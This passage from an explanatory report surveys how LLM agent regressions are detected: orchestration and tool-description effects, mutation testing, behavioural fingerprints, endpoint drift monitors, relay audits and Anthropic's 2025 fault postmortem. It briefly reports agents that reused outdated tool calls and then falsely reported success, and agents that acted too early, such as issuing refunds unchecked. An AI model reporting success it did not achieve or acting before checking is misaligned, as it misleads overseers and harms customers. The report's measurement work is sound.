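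Other experiments also found that the effect depends on the model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran 570 cases three times each with every model in two kinds of orchestration: software associated with the model's own family, and Inspect, a general framework for evaluations. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better with its own family's software than in Inspect, while GLM's did 6.8 points worse. Going by the majority result of three runs, Qwen's model did better with its own family's software on 75 cases and better in Inspect on 59, so the results differed on 134 cases but the net difference was only 16. On one set of cases, changing GLM's orchestration hardly affected the overall failure rate but changed the typical failure. With GLM's own software, the agent acted too early in 66% of runs and failed to act in 1%, compared with 29% and 37% in Inspect. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these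 two failures, even though they are not equally bad if, for example, acting too early means issuing a refund without checking the order and failing to act means leaving the customer waiting.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of orchestration explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, the model 2.7% and the task itself 32%. Here too, orchestration mattered more for one model, Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one product than in the other two. A change of orchestration can also lower the score without affecting the agent's work. The same experiment lost 13 runs because two products installed a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed when an agent rebuilt certain components.

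Some published differences are much larger. Starace's comparison on GAIA found effects of up to 28 points within one model, according to *Mingbird* (2026). Such gaps may partly reflect how well the researchers connected each product to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one product scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A team that moves an agent to new orchestration faces the same risk, and a large drop straight after the move is more likely to come from a faulty connection than from a worse design.

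Most edits to orchestration are much smaller than a change of product. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested successive releases of one coding product on a fixed model. The share of solved tasks fluctuated around 30.5%, with no trend over time. Token use per task rose from 24.2% below the study's reference level in earlier releases to as much as 19.6% above it in the latest ones. Individual releases could still have been regressions, since a bad release followed by a repair leaves no trend. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with a release from a year earlier and found a difference of at most one task in 45. This is limited evidence that the two releases perform equally well, because a test of 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

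Deliberate improvements can also fail to carry over to other tasks. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), edits to the orchestration alone raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.9% to 38.0%, but edits of the same kind left the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 unchanged at 8.9%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that a larger model helped one coding agent more than another when they scored the agents' programs on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, that difference shrank by three quarters and could have been due to chance.

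### Editing prompts and tools

There is less evidence on small prompt edits, although they are probably the most common change teams make. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) had language models revise an agent's instructions after seeing its earlier runs, and tested the revisions on 40 bug-fixing tasks. It also kept retesting the original instructions, whose score changed between tests. With one model, that score fell in all three series of tests, so comparing revisions with only the first measurement would have misstated any gain. One revision lost 12.5 points, or five of the 40 tasks, but this was within the benchmark's range of variation for unchanged instructions. An experiment with so few tasks can detect a disastrous revision but not a slightly harmful one.

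The evidence on tools is clearer. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, so an edit to the description can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. The providers of those services write the descriptions and can change them at any time.

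*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) introduced defects into MCP tool descriptions one at a time and recorded which tools the models chose. Defects in the explanation of what a tool does had the largest effect, at 11.6%, followed by inaccurate details at 8.8%. When several services could do the same job, models chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The study did not measure whether the agent finished its task. Choosing a different tool does no harm if the two are equivalent, but a team's carefully tested tool can lose traffic because somebody improved the description of a rival one.

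*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) measured agents' performance on whole tasks as MCP services changed. Nine of the eleven kinds of change made agents worse. The most harmful were rewriting tool descriptions and adding new tools. Removing a tool did little damage, and replacing a tool or removing some of its parameters helped slightly. A new tool can distract an agent from one that worked, because the agent reads the whole list at each step. Developers usually think of additions as safe because existing programs ignore functions they don't call. The paper attributes most of the harm to repeated trial and error after the change disrupted a stable routine.

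A change to a tool does more harm when an agent remembers using the old version. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had used a tool before, and kept some record of it, with agents new to the task. After a silent change to the tool, the experienced agents failed most tasks, while the new ones mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier call even when the tool's current definition showed the change, and then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. The effect appeared with every form of memory tested, from conversation histories to saved notes, and grew with the amount of experience.

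Most evaluation suites start each run from a clean state, and Xu and colleagues found that agents in that state were mostly unharmed. Such a suite could pass while the agent in production, with months of saved notes, fails. A team whose agent has a memory should run part of its suite with a copy of the production memory. Deleting the memory won't always help, because in the same experiments agents relied on experience to succeed when a tool's documentation was incomplete.

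### Testing a suite with deliberate faults

An evaluation suite can pass a new version because nothing is wrong or because the suite doesn't cover what broke. Huo and colleagues write that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for deciding when a suite is adequate. Software engineers can check a suite's adequacy with mutation testing. They make copies of a program with small faults added, called mutants, and run the tests on them. The share of mutants the tests detect is the mutation score.

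Bhardwaj adapts the method to agents, using twelve kinds of alteration. Four change the prompt by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering instructions, inserting irrelevant text or dropping an instruction. Three change the tools by removing one, reordering the list or corrupting a description. Two swap the model for a similar or weaker one, and three shorten, pollute or reorder the material the agent reads. An agent's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a single different result doesn't count as detection. The test suite detects an alteration if, on at least one scenario, the verdict changes, the pass rates differ significantly and by a minimum amount, or the outputs or traces have a different distribution.

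The last condition makes the score hard to interpret. Replacing "summarize" with "condense" may change the length of the answers without making any of them worse, but this would still count as a detected mutant. The definition also doesn't correct for the number of scenarios. With 50 scenarios tested at the 5% level, a suite would "detect" 92% of mutants that have no effect, if the tests are independent. A team that wants to know whether its suite can catch regressions should count only significant drops in success, and should include some unaltered copies of the agent to see how often the suite flags them.

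The other obstacle is the number of runs required. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs per version, so testing one mutant of each kind would take 2,580 runs per scenario, plus 215 for the baseline. Severe faults take far fewer runs to detect. A team could start by removing each tool in turn and checking that at least one task fails.

Bhardwaj also offers a theorem that a high mutation score guarantees a certain chance of catching real regressions. The theorem assumes that complicated faults usually come with simple ones resembling the mutants. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated this assumption for agents at scale, and the published results contain no mutation scores.

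*Chronicle* (2026) uses mutants for a narrower purpose, to check tests of code written to prevent a known failure. It turns a recorded failed run into a test that replays most of the steps and runs the new code only at the relevant ones. On six recorded failures, the tests flagged every version without the repair, accepted the repaired versions and detected mutants (altered copies of the repair) that a full replay missed. Because the model's recorded answers stay fixed, its randomness doesn't affect the tests, but they also can't show whether a new prompt or model makes the agent worse.

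Tests that a language model writes after a change can treat faults in the new code as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) injected 60,780 faults into 145 proposed code changes in ordinary software and had language models write tests for the results. The tests revealed 2.4% to 4.8% of the faults and enforced 8.4% to 16.9%, meaning that they would fail if someone repaired the fault. Teams that build agents run the same risk when they record a new version's behaviour and adopt it as the expected result.

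### Behavioural fingerprints and AgentAssay's experiment

A pass or fail result records very little of what happened in a run. Bhardwaj proposes summarising each trace as a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that describe how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it hit errors and recovered, and what the run cost. A test can then compare the fingerprints of two versions instead of their pass rates.

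Hotelling's test, a standard method from the 1930s, compares the averages of many measurements at once. If f̄_b and f̄_c are the average fingerprints of the baseline and the candidate, from n_b and n_c runs, the test statistic is

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] × (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies between runs and how the numbers vary together. With a single number, T² is just the square of the ordinary t-statistic. With several, dividing by S has a useful effect. Suppose a team records only steps and tokens, with 25 runs per version, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because longer runs use more tokens. The 5% threshold for T² is then about 6.5. If both averages rise by half a standard deviation, T² is 3.3, which is unremarkable. If steps rise by half a standard deviation while tokens fall by the same amount, T²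 is 62.5. Two separate tests would treat these cases alike, but the second breaks a pattern that normally holds and so is much stronger evidence of a change.

When a regression comes with a clear change in behaviour, a fingerprint test can need far fewer runs than a pass/fail test. If an edit shifts one of the fingerprint's 14 uncorrelated numbers by a full standard deviation, Hotelling's test needs a little over 50 runs per version to detect the shift with 90% power. A pass/fail test needs 215 to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. But the fingerprint test would flag the same shift even if the success rate had not fallen.

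The fingerprint test can also miss a regression completely. A ticket agent that starts sending billing questions to the wrong department may still take the same steps, use the same tool and write answers of the same length. Bhardwaj's proof that the fingerprint test needs no more runs than a pass/fail test assumes that the fingerprint includes the pass rate, but the pass rate isn't among the 14 numbers listed.

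AgentAssay, the software that implements these ideas, has an experiment behind it with 7,605 runs, five models and three kinds of task, at a total cost of $227. The part that compares detection methods covered four of the models:

| Method | Average runs | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, pass/fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass/fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
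| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 94% |

There was no regression to detect in the experiment that produced what Bhardwaj presents as the most striking result, the contrast between 0% and 86%. Nobody injected a fault, and every model passed every run, so the pass/fail methods were correct to report no regression. The fingerprint test reported some difference in behaviour 86% of the time, but the paper doesn't describe any change between the two sides of that comparison. If both sides were the same agent, the 86% would be a false alarm rate.

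The sequential test's 78% saving is also less informative than it looks. The test took 22 runs on average with a spread of zero, which is what an unbroken series of passes always produces, because each pass moves the score by the same amount. For a baseline of 100% and a ten-point drop, each pass lowers the score by 0.105, so the 22nd pass takes it below the boundary of −2.25. Any agent that never fails would produce the same saving, so the similar savings in all three kinds of task do little to support the paper's claim that the method generalises.

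The full system analysed stored traces, so it did no new runs. This can work for checking past behaviour, such as whether the agent ever broke a rule. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version has got worse, because that version has no traces yet.

The tasks were very small. Four of the models averaged 106 to 142 tokens per run, and the fifth averaged 561. By comparison, the instructions and tool definitions that Claude Code sends with every step came to 16,600 tokens in Liu and Han's experiment. The five models' runs were too short to include many of the accumulating errors, failed tools and recoveries that make long tasks hard, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that Bhardwaj estimates cost $5 to $15 per run.

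Fingerprints are still useful because they need no grader, so a team can compute them for every production run and inspect some traces when they change unusually. The team would quickly spot an agent that runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". But the orchestration experiments suggest that many such alarms would not be regressions. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, token use tended to rise across releases, with large swings between some of them, while the share of solved tasks showed no trend. Liu and Han found that, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, one product cost three to four times as much as another with no detectable gain in passes. A team might well want to know about a fourfold increase in cost, but blocking every release with a new fingerprint would stop many harmless ones.

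### The missing experiment with injected regressions

To test how well fingerprints detect regressions, researchers need agents that have got worse by a known amount. They could follow the design of Kübler and colleagues, who tested their method on harmless reruns as well as on damaged models. Researchers would start with an agent that succeeds about 90% of the time on tasks with many steps. They would prepare perhaps ten harmful versions, for example with a misleading tool description or a shortened error message, and ten harmless ones, with synonyms in the prompt or a new order of tools. They would run each version many times to measure how much its success rate had fallen, if at all. They would then give each detection method the same small sample of runs from every version, and score it by the share of harmful versions it caught and the share of harmless ones it flagged.

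About 750 runs per version are enough to detect a five-point drop from 90%, so testing the twenty versions and the baseline would take 15,750 runs. At 40 cents a run, roughly what Claude Opus 5.5 cost on Liu and Han's hard coding tasks, they would cost about $6,300. Bhardwaj wrote in the original report that experiments with injected regressions were in preparation. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment for behavioural fingerprints.

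## What outside measurement of providers' endpoints shows

Most teams rent their agent's model from a provider and call it through an endpoint, the address and model name under which the provider serves it. They can't see the weights, software or machines behind the endpoint, but anyone can send it the same requests at intervals and compare the answers. Researchers first did this with benchmark questions and later with requests that cost a small fraction of a cent.

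### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 did as follows:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
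| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered by an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the marks stopped the programs from running. A product that stripped the marks would have done at least as well after the change. It would have solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26 with the March version, but the test is too small to prove an improvement. A product that ran the reply as it came would have solved four fifths fewer problems than before. The agent's result improved after the change, for a similar reason. Its orchestration required replies in a fixed format, and in the example that Chen and colleagues examined, the March version found the right answer but broke the format, so the agent returned an error.

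Many people shared the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper had measured behaviour rather than capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which providers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which capabilities a given prompt brings out. They also found that the first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so in their view both were guessing.

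Chen and colleagues' revised paper, the source of the figures above, includes 500 composites and still reports a large drop. The two analyses probably disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor. The March version could recognise a number divisible by 2 or 5, so it did much better on an ordinary mix of composites. The June version usually skipped the working, although the prompt included an instruction to do it. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the gap came from the June version not following it.

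For a team whose agent relied on that instruction, this was a regression because success had dropped with the same prompt, even if a new prompt could have restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice to see how often its answers changed. On a survey of opinions, 2.8% and 7.0% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between runs of the same version, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, complains that studies of deployed models don't state the smallest change they could have detected, and describes the two same-version figures as the closest thing in print to a proper test of an unchanged model.

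The March and June versions had separate names, so this was a comparison of two releases. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses the harder question of whether a single name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, still leads to the same configuration as last month. In one case, different testers ran ChatGPT-5 through the same API model name in August and October 2025. In August it showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in the test conversations, and by October the balance had reversed, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A difference in set-up between the two groups could explain some of this, but both groups got roughly the same results for ChatGPT-4o, which makes a real change in ChatGPT-5 more likely.

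### Comparing two sets of answers

Benchmarks are an expensive way to notice a change because each question yields only a right or wrong mark. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. Their standard test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a trusted copy of the model. It then counts how many positions in each pair of texts hold the same token, and computes

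distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose endpoint A answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and endpoint B 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two answers from A match 68% of the time, two from B 52%, and one from each 56%. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the two endpoints had the same split. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can run a permutation test, which involves shuffling all the answers into two random piles many times and counting how often the piles are at least as far apart as the original two sets.

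With 250 answers from each of the two models compared, the test had a median power of 77% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

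However, the distance between two endpoints is a poor guide to how much they differ in quality. On programming problems, it accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Two endpoints can both fail nearly every problem and still be far apart if one writes incorrect programs and the other writes nonsense.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results when the change is compression to 8 bits. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its 5% false alarm rate. The paper also reports large distances between copies of one model running on different serving software. These are described as false results, which is right if the question is whether the provider swapped the model, but a team that wants to know whether its agent's inputs have changed in any way would count them as correct.

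### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some endpoints return token probabilities, usually as logarithms, along with the generated token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of the batching and hardware effects described earlier, so one reading can't be compared directly with another. The method averages each token's log-probability over one set of requests and over a later set, then takes the mean absolute difference across tokens. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

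To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by how often it rated a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for one round of requests per hour at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Requests per round | Score | Cost per year |
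|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. Each test in the experiment compared ten rounds with ten others, so a monitor running one round per hour needs about 20 hours to compare two periods.

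The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to follow 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. They flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule excludes many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

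They flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. All but three changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public.

Most of these alarms cannot be checked against an independent record. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably came from a trivial change. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a cosmetic edit to the software that converts tokens into text.

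The method works only where providers reveal log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make the requests more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. The method checks only the first token, so it would miss a setting that shortened long answers without changing how they begin.

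### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where the model has two equally likely first tokens, because even a tiny change can make one token more likely than the other.

Low temperature magnifies this effect. A model gives each token a score, and the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e^(g/T), where g is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. At an exact tie, g is zero and each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 52.5% to 47.5%, and a tester would need about 3,400 samples to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, the ratio becomes e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so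 the endpoint returns the same token almost every time and a few samples are enough to reveal the change.

Without a tie, low temperature makes a small update harder to detect. If the gap was 1 before the update and is 0.9 after it, the model picks the leading token every time in both cases, so its output doesn't reveal the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the evidence per sample grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to zero for any other.

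In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and slight variation between requests make them common in practice. To find them, the method sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. The method then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference.

Each later check sends five such prompts three times each. Using several prompts matters because an unchanged endpoint with two equally likely answers to each prompt will give three identical answers to any one prompt 25% of the time, but will do so on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

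In tests on altered versions of nine small models, this method scored 0.90 on the same scale as before, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that uses only text scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. This method still scored 0.87 on models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, about the smallest update a developer could make.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because this sample contained only cheap endpoints and the alarm rule was different. Together AI's public change log confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29 the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different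 model. In a wider survey, the method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

### Endpoint fingerprints and audits of resellers

Border inputs are specific to one model, so a monitor may have to search for new ones after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every endpoint and every date. Their system sends 800 short requests, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the results with a baseline. It combines the evidence from successive comparisons by the betting method explained earlier, declares a change when the total passes a threshold, and then starts again with a new baseline. (These fingerprints describe an endpoint's answers, unlike Bhardwaj's, which describe an agent's traces.)

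Leshin and colleagues tested the system by secretly changing a model it was monitoring. It detected each switch to a new model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit compression at the next hourly check. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

They also monitored several providers of one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one at nearly every check. A provider that spreads requests over different kinds of machine will look different from hour to hour, so constant alarms do not necessarily mean constant updates. In December, Parasail confirmed that an alarm on its endpoint was caused by its switch to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

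Resellers, or relays, pass requests on to other companies' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit them with five simple requests to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a list. When asked to choose at random, a model gives some answers much more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers to that question from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own.

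The method combines the resulting five p-values so that one strong result counts even if the other four questions show no difference. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005. Miao and colleagues tried every ordered pairing of 16 models, 240 substitutions in all. The hardest to detect was Tencent's hy3 served in place of GLM-5.3, but the average p-value was still about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct.

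A relay that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. The distance measured in model equality testing grows with the square of the share of requests affected, so if a relay diverts one request in five, the distance is a twenty-fifth of its full size. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share from the answer counts, but have tested this only in simulations. They also found that an honest relay can fail the audit if it adds its own system prompt or overrides a sampling setting. Such a failure is a false alarm for somebody who suspects fraud, but it may be useful to a team whose agent depends on those settings.

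### Public trackers that rerun coding tasks

A public tracker can measure success directly by giving an agent the same kind of work every day. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because running it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

MarginLab, an independent group, runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code every day on selected problems from SWE-Bench-Pro. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the newest release of Claude Code and the best current model. The tracker started with 50 tasks a day. Its developers have said that the daily confidence intervals are too wide to be very useful and that weekly figures are more sensitive.

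The sample-size formulas explain why. Suppose the agent normally passes 60% of such tasks, and the tracker has enough history to estimate that rate accurately. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, the smallest drop detectable from one day of 50 runs is about 20 percentage points. It falls to 8 points with a week of 350 runs and 4 with a month of 1,500. Repeating the same 50 tasks would remove the noise from differences in task difficulty, which made up about half of the variance for one agent in the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. If the same share applied here, the smallest detectable drop would be about 14 points in a day and 5 or 6 in a week.

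A public tracker would detect a collapse like the one in the Monday and Wednesday story within about a day, but would need weeks to confirm a loss of a few points. Any drop it finds may come from the model or from the latest release of Claude Code, because the tracker updates both.

### Dated snapshots and moving aliases

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot name usually includes a date, and developers take it to mean one fixed version of the model. An alias, such as a name ending in "-latest", points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. The difference matters to a team that wants to choose when its agent's model changes, but a dated name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same.

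In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06, and began serving it to developers who requested the previous one, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. Google wrote in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the earlier version "now points to the most recent version" and that developers needed to do nothing. Because the notice came with the change, developers could not test the new model before they were switched to it.

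In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another posted the record of a request for model version 03-25. The response's version field showed 05-06, and the reply had used its entire limit of 8,192 tokens. The developer thought the new model's longer reasoning had used up the limit. A fault like this can break an agent even if the new model is more capable, and a team can spot the redirection simply by recording the version field of every response.

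Other developers in the thread replied that Google had always reserved the right to change preview models without notice. The complainants accepted this, but argued that nobody would put a date in a model name that could be redirected to any model. The same thing happened later. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that 05-06 had become worse and now resembled the production model, and a reply confirmed that the name had been redirected to gemini-2.5-pro.

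Snapshots also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and then required developers to move off them. ModelsLab, a vendor of model access, writes that Google gave developers 11 days in early 2026 to leave gemini-3-pro-preview, although it had promised at least two weeks in its documentation. ModelsLab also reports that Google's "-latest" alias had moved to the successor three days before the shutdown.

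Even a provider that honours a model snapshot may promise only that the weights will stay the same, so it can still change the hardware, the serving software or the way it batches requests. Such changes are not necessarily frequent. For example, log-probability tracking flagged no change on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025.

### What an alarm means for an agent

An endpoint alarm is most useful when an agent's success rate has already dropped. At 0.86 flagged changes a year, a given two-day period has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing one. If a monitor flags a change on the day a team's pass rate collapses, coincidence is unlikely, and a change by the provider becomes a more likely cause than the team's own last edit. This reasoning doesn't apply to an endpoint that triggers an alarm at nearly every check.

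An alarm alone doesn't show much about whether the agent got worse. The confirmed causes include a different model at Together AI, which could ruin a carefully tuned agent, and replacement hardware at Parasail, which probably altered many texts but few outcomes. Even a measured drop in answer quality may not carry over to the agent, because monitors send very short prompts without tools and often switch off the model's reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as that share rose, but with reasoning on, they hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. An agent that reasons before each step might therefore be unaffected by a change that a monitor clearly detects.

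Monitors of this kind also can't detect changes to a provider's own agent product. Anthropic can change Claude Code's prompt, tools and orchestration without changing the underlying endpoint. Similarly, altered system prompts for Grok, xAI's model, reached users of the social network X on three occasions in 2025. A monitor that queried xAI's developer endpoint would not have detected them. For such products, outsiders have to rely on trackers that run the whole agent, users' complaints and what the provider discloses.

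## What providers' incident reports and users' complaints show

An outside monitor can show when an endpoint changed, but usually only the provider can find out why. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several times their products got worse. These accounts confirm that regressions like the one in the Monday and Wednesday story happen, and explain how the faults got past the companies' own tests.

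### Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the investigation found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

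The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to those servers and got worse answers, for reasons Anthropic doesn't explain. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, and the share of misdirected requests began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

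Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually did too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, which made users' reports look contradictory.

A rare fault barely changes an average. Suppose misrouting lowered an agent's success rate from 90% to 70%, but only in 0.8% of runs. The overall rate would fall by 0.16 points, and a team would need about 600,000 runs per version to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. If misrouting affected 16% of runs, the rate would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,700 runs per version would be enough. But a test of any size would have missed the fault if its requests bypassed the load balancer that handled customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

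Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to its own platforms on September 16. Customers using the same model through other companies' clouds were much less exposed. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a bad configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

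Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent makes a stray syntax error and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program will pass, even though the user saw the error and waited longer for the result.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced Anthropic's first notice about the problem. In it, Anthropic blamed a 56.5-hour drop in the quality of Opus 4.1 on a rollout of the software that runs the models. Anthropic published its full account about three weeks after that period ended, adding two more faults and several more affected models.

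The third fault was in the selection of tokens. Before the server picks the next token at random, it discards the implausible ones. To find the plausible tokens quickly, Anthropic's TPU software used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which looks for the k most probable tokens without fully sorting the list. Missing a token near the bottom of that group does little harm, but a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut miss the most probable token. If an agent is writing a program, for example, the model might give a 97% probability to a closing bracket, which is the correct next token. If the shortcut misses the bracket, the server has to choose among tokens that share the remaining 3%, and almost any of them will be wrong.

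A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 had unintentionally hidden the fault in approximate top-k. It was meant to stop the most probable token from occasionally vanishing. The token vanished because the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so two parts of the calculation could rank different tokens first. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed this rounding mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary.

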